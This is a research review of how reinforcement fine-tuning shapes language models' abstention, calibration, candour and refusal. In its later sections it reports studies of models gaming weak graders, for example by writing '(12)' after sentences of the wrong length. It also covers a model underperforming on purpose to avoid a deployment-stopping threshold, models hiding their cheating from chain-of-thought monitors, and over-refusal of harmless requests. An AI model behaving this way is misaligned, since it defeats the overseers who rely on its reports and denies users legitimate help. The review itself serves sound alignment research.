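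There is less evidence about leading proprietary models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained 8B models to abstain and compared one with three proprietary systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. On questions with no known answer, the small model was better at both abstaining and answering when it should. The proprietary models had more factual knowledge, especially about recent events, but at least in those systems, this did not bring correspondingly better abstention.

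### Giving abstention its own value

Unanswerable problems teach a model to abstain when a question is flawed. For questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with the +1 and −1 reward described earlier and varied the value of abstention. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could read retrieved documents:

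| Training | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstention scores −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention scores −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstention scores 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstention scores +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Treating abstention as an error almost eliminated it. Giving it a reward of 0 instead lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the number of wrong answers. Abstention started at 7.7% and rose as soon as it scored better than a wrong answer, so a starting rate of several per cent was enough for the model to learn from in this case. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the neutral reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

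Raising the reward for abstention shifted the balance toward abstaining, as expected, but GRPO can make the exact size of that reward irrelevant. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, as happens on questions the model always gets wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the reward's size, so a small reward has the same effect as a large one. This may be why a reward of just 0.05 led the search agent in *To Answer or to Abstain* to abstain on nearly everything.

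That agent's developers replaced the flat reward with one that depends on the question. They estimate the probability p that the model answers correctly and set the reward for abstaining to 1 − p, with a further penalty if the whole batch abstains too much. Pan and colleagues make a similar adjustment based on the answers in each group, but add it after GRPO has computed the advantages, so that it doesn't change the credit for right and wrong answers. Their reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p and an attempt is worth 2p − 1, so the break-even point is still 50%, although they present the method as an improvement on a fixed 50% threshold. The change doubles the difference between the two options. In a single training run, it beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

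### When abstaining crowds out answering

When abstention has its own reward, a model can learn to abstain on every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, and it stopped learning because every response then earned the same reward.

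They traced this to the groups that influence abstention early in training. Most contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining got a positive advantage. Far fewer contained a right answer, which could have discouraged abstaining. Abstaining therefore increased at the expense of answering, even though the model had started out abstaining on just 6% of questions.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, give a mathematical account of such a collapse. Let the model answer with probability σ(v) and abstain otherwise, and let q be the probability that its answer is right. The effects of the reward and of the KL penalty on v are

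reward: σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [(1 + λ)q − λ]

KL penalty: −σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · β(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the starting value. Both contain the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which also slowed the weak skill in the bandit model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The pull of the KL penalty therefore fades just when the model needs it most.

The collapse also requires questions to share parameters. If every question had its own v, the model would learn to answer the questions it knew and abstain on the rest. When questions share a general tendency to answer, wrong answers to some can lower that tendency for all of them. This happens only if answering everything loses points on average. That condition fits the two experiments above. Before training, Gao and colleagues' model gave more wrong answers than right ones on Natural Questions, while Wei and colleagues'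 model gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG when it had documents to read.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They tracked 500 other questions it could answer. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, and it stayed there for 8,000 steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they repeated the run without the reward signal from the questions it usually got wrong, the median stayed at 100%. All three pairs of runs gave the same result.

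Removing the updates for one set of questions eliminated the damage to another set, which is some of the clearest evidence of interference in a language model. A 7B model also showed the plateau that ray interference predicts. Its probability of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps, and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Many training runs would have ended long before that. However, the 7B result comes from a single run, and both experiments limited the first token to two options, one for answering and one for refusing. This limit makes the general tendency to answer matter much more than it would in free text.

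The same work shows another way GRPO can override a developer's choice of penalty. When a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one attempt, that attempt's advantage has the same size whether it is right or wrong, whatever the value of λ. The penalty is effectively 1, so the break-even confidence is 50%, even if the developer set λ to 4.5 to make the model answer only when it was at least 82% sure. Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer with a stated confidence during training, and deciding when to abstain only after deployment.

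In longer answers, a model can become too cautious without saying "I don't know". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded Qwen3-4B only if every sentence in its answer had support. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The model made fewer claims because the reward penalised unsupported content and ignored omissions. When the researchers also rewarded coverage, both measures ended above their starting levels.

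### Changing how often the model abstains beforehand

Gao and colleagues came close to changing the initial rate while keeping the later reward the same. Their method has two stages. In the first, part of the data rewards only right answers, and the rest also rewards abstention on questions for which every attempt in the group is wrong. In the second stage, all of the data uses the second rule. They varied the split in the first stage and measured the model after both:

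| First-stage data that rewards only right answers | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 13.7% | 47.0% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

When abstaining could earn a reward on at least a quarter of the first-stage data, the final model abstained on 35% to 50% of questions. When it could not earn a reward on any of that data, the model stopped abstaining in the first stage and never resumed, although the second stage would have rewarded it. Gao and colleagues report that the model produced no abstentions for the reward to reinforce. The model therefore stopped abstaining because the first stage lacked a reward for it, and starvation prevented the second stage from restoring the behaviour.

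The comparison isn't perfect, because the models entered the second stage with different accuracy as well as different abstention rates. But the sudden drop between 75% and 100% is hard to explain in any other way, since 44.5% of the final model's answers were wrong, so it had plenty of occasions to abstain. The result matters for developers who train on mathematics and code first and add broader goals later, because their models may no longer abstain at all by the time abstention earns a reward. The experiment shows only that a behaviour with a rate of practically zero stays there, which could happen without updates for other skills pushing it down.

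Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used supervised fine-tuning to raise the initial abstention rate. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B with GRPO, scoring right answers +1, wrong ones −1 and abstentions −0.25, so answering scores better on average than abstaining when the model is more than 37.5% likely to be right. The model initially abstained on 0.03% of mathematics problems, and reinforcement alone reduced this to 0%. In another run, they first fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, and after reinforcement with the same reward it abstained on 81.2% of the problems.

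The second model earned less reward than the model that never abstained, although its result looks at first like the quick and lasting gain that starvation predicts. It got 8.6% of the problems right and 10.1% wrong, averaging about −0.22. The model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, averaging +0.32. The supervised stage had taught the second model to abstain but had also damaged its mathematics. When the reward for abstaining was −0.95, almost as bad as for a wrong answer, it abstained on only 5.4% of problems but still got just 25.2% right.

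Their results on multiple-choice medical questions look different. "I don't know" was one of the listed options, and the untrained model chose it 6.6% of the time. With the same reward of −0.25, reinforcement alone left this at 7%. A supervised stage like the one above raised abstention to about 60%, and reinforcement then lowered it to 8%. The two models started at very different rates and ended at nearly the same one, as we would expect from a trade-off. But when the supervised stage instead used "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions, the model ended at 21%, so the starting point still mattered.

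Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences could easily be chance. The difference between 0% and 81.2% is too large to be chance, and it occurred in a model that initially abstained 0.03% of the time. When the initial rate was 6.6%, the size of the reward for abstaining mattered more than how rare abstention was. Raising that reward from −0.25 to 0 increased abstention on the medical questions from 7% to 78%, without any supervised examples.

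## Reported confidence and honesty under rewards for correct answers

A model that never abstains can still be useful if it reports how likely each answer is to be right, because readers then know which answers to check. A model that takes a shortcut does less damage if it discloses the shortcut. Unlike abstaining, reporting confidence or disclosing a shortcut doesn't replace the answer, so neither has to reduce the number of correct answers the model gives.

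### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

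Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It reports 90% confidence on five answers, four of which are right, and 60% on the other five, two of which are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here are the three measures for the same ten answers under different reports:

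| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

A model that is right 60% of the time can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by reporting 60% confidence in every answer, but this doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model always reports 100%, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, so its ECE improves whenever its accuracy does, even though it expresses no more doubt than before.

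### What a correctness reward does to confidence

Some researchers measure the confidence a model states in words or numbers, and others use the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A correctness reward affects the two measures differently.

A correctness reward ignores any confidence the model states after its answer, so every report gets the same advantage A. Averaged over every number q the model might write, the update to those tokens is

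A · Σ π(q) ∇ log π(q) = A · ∇ Σ π(q) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. The reward therefore has no direct effect on stated confidence. Any change comes from sampling noise or from updates to other tokens that use the same parameters.

Training does change token probabilities directly, since it makes right answers more likely. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a policy that maximises accuracy must give all its probability to a single correct response. Their proof shows only that such a policy is one of those that maximise accuracy. A policy that splits its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward, so maximising the reward doesn't require extreme confidence in one response.

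In practice, confidence did become extreme. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence on AIME 2024, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, which looks like better calibration. But a version of the measure that counts only groups where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (By the formula they give, this version could never exceed the ECE, so they presumably averaged over only the overconfident answers.)

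For stated confidence, the same measure of overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363 after training, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. However, stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532, little better than chance.

### Decision-making models with almost no doubtful answers

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied models that choose from a short list of options. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, where the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe. They defined confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. These are the results for the 4B model:

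| Training | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense ECE | Moderation accuracy | Moderation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 0.21 | 74.1% | 0.24 |
| Supervised | 79.1% | 0.09 | 87.5% | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 0.17 | 89.0% | 0.11 |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 79.2% | 0.13 | 89.6% | 0.07 |

Ordinary GRPO gave higher accuracy than supervised training but worse calibration. After GRPO, the model's error rates were 18% and 11%, almost the same as its expected calibration error (ECE), as we would expect if it were nearly certain of every answer. Yaldiz and colleagues also attribute most of the fall in ECE under GRPO to higher accuracy.

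Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the untrained models to find out why the overconfidence persisted. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. They conclude that reinforcement cannot improve calibration because there are no calibrated answers to reinforce.

GRPO's reward depended only on whether the decision was right. Even if half of the sampled answers had been well calibrated, they would have earned no more than equally accurate but overconfident ones. The narrow spread of confidence looks like a clear case of starvation, but it would matter only if the developer also rewarded calibration.

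Even then, a loss can act directly on a token's probability, whatever its current value, so the model can learn a new probability without first sampling a behaviour that expresses it. Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy does this by removing the GRPO update from the decision token and training that token with a supervised loss instead. The target is full confidence in the decision if it was right and equal probability for every option if it was wrong. This reduced ECE in all twelve comparisons with ordinary GRPO, with little change in accuracy on average. Because the remedy both adds a training signal for calibration and removes the need to sample doubtful answers, its success can't show whether the obstacle had been the lack of that signal or the need to sample.

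The targets themselves leave the model somewhat overconfident. If a decision has probability p of being right and there are K options, the loss is lowest at a confidence of p + (1 − p)/K. With two options, a model that is right 60% of the time would learn to report 80% confidence. This may be one reason supervised training usually gave a lower ECE.

The comparison with supervised training is also confounded, because the supervised models gave their decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. To test the effect of reasoning, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, with its confidence still close to 1. The decision token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. A model might conclude "safe" in six attempts out of ten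 and "unsafe" in the other four, and be 99% confident each time. Its uncertainty would show up in the variation between attempts, which the decision token's probability doesn't measure.

### Adding a calibration score to the reward

Rewarding calibration directly is a better test of whether doubt is too rare to learn. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR. The model writes its answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence c, and earns

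R = z − (c − z)²

As with the calibration reward alone, the best report is the true probability p of being right, which earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Since p² increases with p, the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true probability. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for similar rewards that use any bounded score for which honest reporting is optimal.

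A logarithmic score is unbounded and can favour deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. Suppose the reward is z + z log c + (1 − z) log(1 − c), where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever it was less than about 65% sure.

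Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested the model on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
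|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Under the correctness reward, the ECE on HotpotQA equalled the error rate and AUROC was 0.50, so the model reported almost complete confidence in every answer. On the other datasets, its calibration got worse while its accuracy hardly changed. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it on the other datasets, but the remaining ECE of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

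The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of just 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

The untrained model rarely expressed useful doubt. It was highly overconfident, and its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Yet RLCR worked without any supervised training beforehand, and its rewards for correctness and calibration both rose smoothly, with no sign of the plateau that ray interference predicts. The graded reward probably helped. A model that reports 85% instead of 95% on a wrong answer is already penalised less, so it can reach 40% in small steps even if it never reports 40% at the start.

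The researchers also tried raising the initial rate. Before a run on mathematics, they fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. ECE on mathematics ended at 0.08, compared with 0.10 without this step. On other subjects, the step lowered ECE from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because of forgetting. If starvation had been the main obstacle, we would have expected a much larger gain on mathematics.

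However, RLCR has the model report its confidence on every training prompt, so it doesn't test what would happen if only a tenth of the batch rewarded calibration and the rest rewarded only correctness.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that adding the two goals together causes a conflict between their gradients. Their argument has three steps:

1. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.
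2. An update that makes right answers more likely therefore also raises average confidence.
3. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two gradients point in opposing directions.

But the proof compares confidence with a fixed accuracy, although the same update raises accuracy. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and reports 90% confidence on right answers and 70% on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 80%, which is 30 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 82% and the gap shrinks to 22 points. Under that condition, average confidence can't rise more than accuracy, because confidence on right and wrong answers differs by at most 100 points. Ma and colleagues' result therefore doesn't establish that accuracy and calibration must conflict, and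 Damani and colleagues' proof shows that one policy can be best for both.

A combined reward can still interfere with learning in another way. Under RLCR, a right answer given with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², a difference of 2c. That difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard problem, one right and six wrong at 10% confidence, and one wrong at 90%. Under GRPO with a correctness reward, the right answer would have an advantage of about 2.6. Under RLCR it gets +0.98, each of the six low-confidence wrong answers gets +0.27, and the overconfident one gets −2.57. The update mostly teaches the model to avoid overconfidence, and it also reinforces the faulty reasoning in six wrong answers. In this case, rewarding calibration could hold back a rare skill, which is the reverse of the original worry.

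Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids this by training the two parts of the response separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The answer's tokens get an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens get an advantage based only on how close the confidence is to a target, which mixes the answer's own result with the share of right answers in its group. DCPO normalises the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, but it also applies each one only to its own tokens. The results below are averages over five mathematics tests, using stated confidence:

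| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate training | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is the best evidence of interference. Combining the two signals made both accuracy and calibration worse, and a real trade-off between accuracy and calibration can't explain losses in both. RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy is harder to judge. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it wasn't asked for a confidence, so asking for one accounts for most of the difference between GRPO and RLCR.

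RLCR did worst on hard problems, as the calculation above would suggest. It matched DCPO on MATH-500, where models answer about 90% of problems correctly, but scored 32.8% on AIME 2024 compared with DCPO's 41.6%, a gap of fewer than three problems out of 30. The pattern was the same on programming tests. Accuracy on the harder LiveCodeBench v5 was 26.7% with RLCR, 31.4% with DCPO and 32.0% with GRPO, while all three methods scored between 93% and 95% on the easier HumanEval+.

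DCPO's target is not ideal either, because the reward depends on the absolute distance between the reported confidence and the target. Suppose the target gives equal weight to the answer's own result and the group's success rate, and the model is right 60% of the time but can't tell which attempts succeed. The target is then 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, so the model earns the most reward by always reporting 80%, even though it is right only 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues also tried using only the group's success rate, which removes this bias, but ECE rose to 0.209. The model apparently needed the individual results to learn which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

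### Reasoning models with better calibration

Reinforcement doesn't always leave a model less calibrated. Tu and colleagues compared pairs of models on factual questions that both models had attempted. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.317 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1's accuracy was only 7 percentage points higher, so at least part of the drop in ECE must have come from more realistic confidence.

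This comparison leaves out the questions that only R1 attempted, where its confidence may have been least justified. R1's training also included supervised stages and several kinds of reward, so the improvement may not come from the correctness reward. In smaller Qwen models, calibration got worse. At 14B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.598 in the ordinary model to 0.692 after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and was 0.684 in a model trained with reinforcement. At 32B, the corresponding figures were 0.591, 0.640 and 0.600. Most of the increase in ECE therefore appeared with supervised reasoning training, not reinforcement.

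### Training models to confess

No simple rule can score a model's honesty about its own conduct the way the Brier score scores its confidence. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes using a second model as a judge. After the first model answers, a system message tells it to report which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. The judge rewards this confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the main answer's reward, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

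OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure covers all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of them, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

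In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge graded the answers less accurately, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

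*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the chances of success to explain why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating is the better way to earn the task reward. When it confesses, the model can point to the exact trick it used, which is easy to check. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time and a false denial only half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward than denying.

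The argument is weaker for subtle failures. To reject a false claim that nothing went wrong, the judge has to find the flaw on its own, which may be as hard as grading the original work. If the judge usually misses the flaw, denying it earns as much reward as admitting it.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model already made few false admissions. When it had misbehaved, it had often said it was unsure before training, and afterwards it was much more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure. Results got worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid crossing a threshold that would have stopped its deployment.

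Confession training removes two of the conditions for starvation. The system message always includes a request for a confession, so the model can earn a reward without first volunteering one. The judge also needs no labels showing what the model really did, so a developer can add confessions to every training environment rather than only to a small set of safety prompts. But the model already admitted some failures before this training, so these experiments don't show whether the method could teach honesty to a model that almost never admitted any. A confession also leaves the main answer unchanged, so the answer may still mislead a user who reads nothing else.

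### When training suppresses candour

Models can also become less candid because training discourages candour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small, non-production training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. If signs of cheating in the reasoning lower the reward, a model can get a higher reward by cheating less or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

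During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If total cheating also rose by 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

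Starvation is a poor explanation here, because the model initially mentioned about 89% of its cheating, which was often enough for training to reinforce. The comparison run suggests that the model mentioned its cheating less often later because doing so lowered the reward. Longer training under the same pressure, or more prompts that tempted the model to cheat, would probably have made the problem worse. The remedy is to make the reward independent of the reasoning.

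Developers can also expose written reasoning to the reward by accident, even in production models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure alone doesn't show that these models became less candid, because the reward function may not have penalised the exposed reasoning.

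## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Most released chat models already refuse many harmful requests before reinforcement fine-tuning begins, whereas many of the models in the abstention experiments hardly ever abstained. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks unsafe answers across the training stages of OLMo 3, an open 7B model. The model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test after pretraining, but its chat version did so for only 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Premise 1, a low initial rate, therefore fails for most of these requests. The more likely danger is that later training erodes the model's existing tendency to refuse.

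### Two error rates

A model with well-calibrated refusals declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Measuring this takes two error rates: harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it declines.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and it fulfils 20 of the harmful ones and declines 5 of the harmless ones. Its developer then trains it to decline anything that mentions a weapon, a drug or a password. It now fulfils only 2 harmful requests but declines 40 harmless ones, so its total errors rise from 25 to 42. A test with only harmful requests would show the improvement but not the additional refusals of harmless requests.

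Over-refusal is also hard to compare between papers. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two supervised safety methods, SafePath and STAR-1, on a 7B DeepSeek model. Over-refusal on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and 36.4% with STAR-1. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0% and 2.4% for the same methods, model and test. Differences in training or grading must account for most of that gap, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

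### Refusal after training on mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether rewards for correct mathematics or code weaken refusal. They compared six models trained with verifiable rewards, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, with the models they started from. Their five test sets contain 1,418 prompts: 1,000 varied harmful requests, 178 requests for hate speech, 100 about physical dangers, 100 other harmful questions and 40 on controversial topics. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. Weighting the five sets by size gives these rates:

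| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
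| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards maintains safety. But the whole decrease came from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers most of the time before reinforcement. In the other four runs, harmful answers became slightly more common. The 32B model refused harmful requests most reliably, but its rate of harmful answers on the largest test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too large a change to be chance.

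The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven, because the supervised models learned much more. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised the 32B model's accuracy on AIME24 from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one extra problem out of 30, while the supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The 32B model changed so little that training had little chance to weaken its refusals. The 7B base model is a better test, since reinforcement raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2% while its rate of harmful answers rose by less than three points. Cho and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether any of the models became more or less likely to refuse harmless requests.

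### The bound on safety drift

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect little change. They treat an answer as following one of a finite number of paths, r. On a given prompt, each path has a fixed probability g(r) of succeeding at the task and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. By the same result that Dymetman uses, the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), so the safety rate changes by exactly

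Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where both the covariance and the average are over paths from the starting model. If successful paths are no safer or less safe than unsuccessful ones, the covariance is zero and so is the change. The covariance is also zero on any prompt where every answer earns the same reward.

Suppose instead that a coding prompt asks for something harmful, and that the reward depends only on whether the code works. The starting model refuses 90% of the time and writes working code the other 10%. With β = 0.5, w is 1 for a refusal and e², or about 7.4, for working code. The average of w is 1.64 and the covariance is −0.58, so the refusal rate falls by 35 percentage points to 55%. With the much smaller β that many developers use, refusals on this prompt would almost disappear.

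Cho and colleagues also bound the worst-case change in the safety rate on such prompts by the square root of the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one. In this example the bound is 1.17, which gives no protection because a safety rate can't change by more than 1.

The larger limitation is that the proof finds the ideal policy for each prompt separately, which assumes that training on mathematics problems doesn't change how the model answers harmful requests. In a real network, the answers to both depend on the same parameters, and as in the bandit model, training may stop long before the policy is close to ideal. The theorem therefore rules out one cause of safety drift, a reward that favours unsafe answers, but not interference or forgetting.

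### Why on-policy training stays near its starting point

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a different reason why reinforcement fine-tuning might preserve refusal. They trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, with dozens of training settings. They then tested each model on six older skills, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. As the model improved on the new task, its older skills stayed nearly unchanged under GRPO but declined substantially under supervised fine-tuning.

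Many policies can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its answers, by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Reinforcing the right answers equally until the failures disappear raises A to 75% and B to 25%, which keeps their 3 to 1 ratio. The KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Supervised training on examples that all use method B would also eliminate the failures, but it would move the model to 100% B, at a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

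Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, such as a convex set of possible policies.

To test whether this distance explains forgetting, they took a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to classify digits as odd or even, and trained it further on the digits alone. The KL divergence on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure. Supervised learning on the labels that kept the network closest to its starting point caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

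They also tested whether reinforcement learning protects against forgetting by sampling from the current model or by penalising wrong answers, and found that the sampling explains it. A method that sampled from the current model but ignored its wrong answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while one that penalised wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

In the language models, the KL divergence predicted forgetting less accurately, with an R² of 0.71. The six older skills did not include refusing harmful requests. Shenfeld and colleagues also have no explanation for why moving further on one task damages others. Still, their results fit the contrast that Cho and colleagues found between reinforcement and supervised training.

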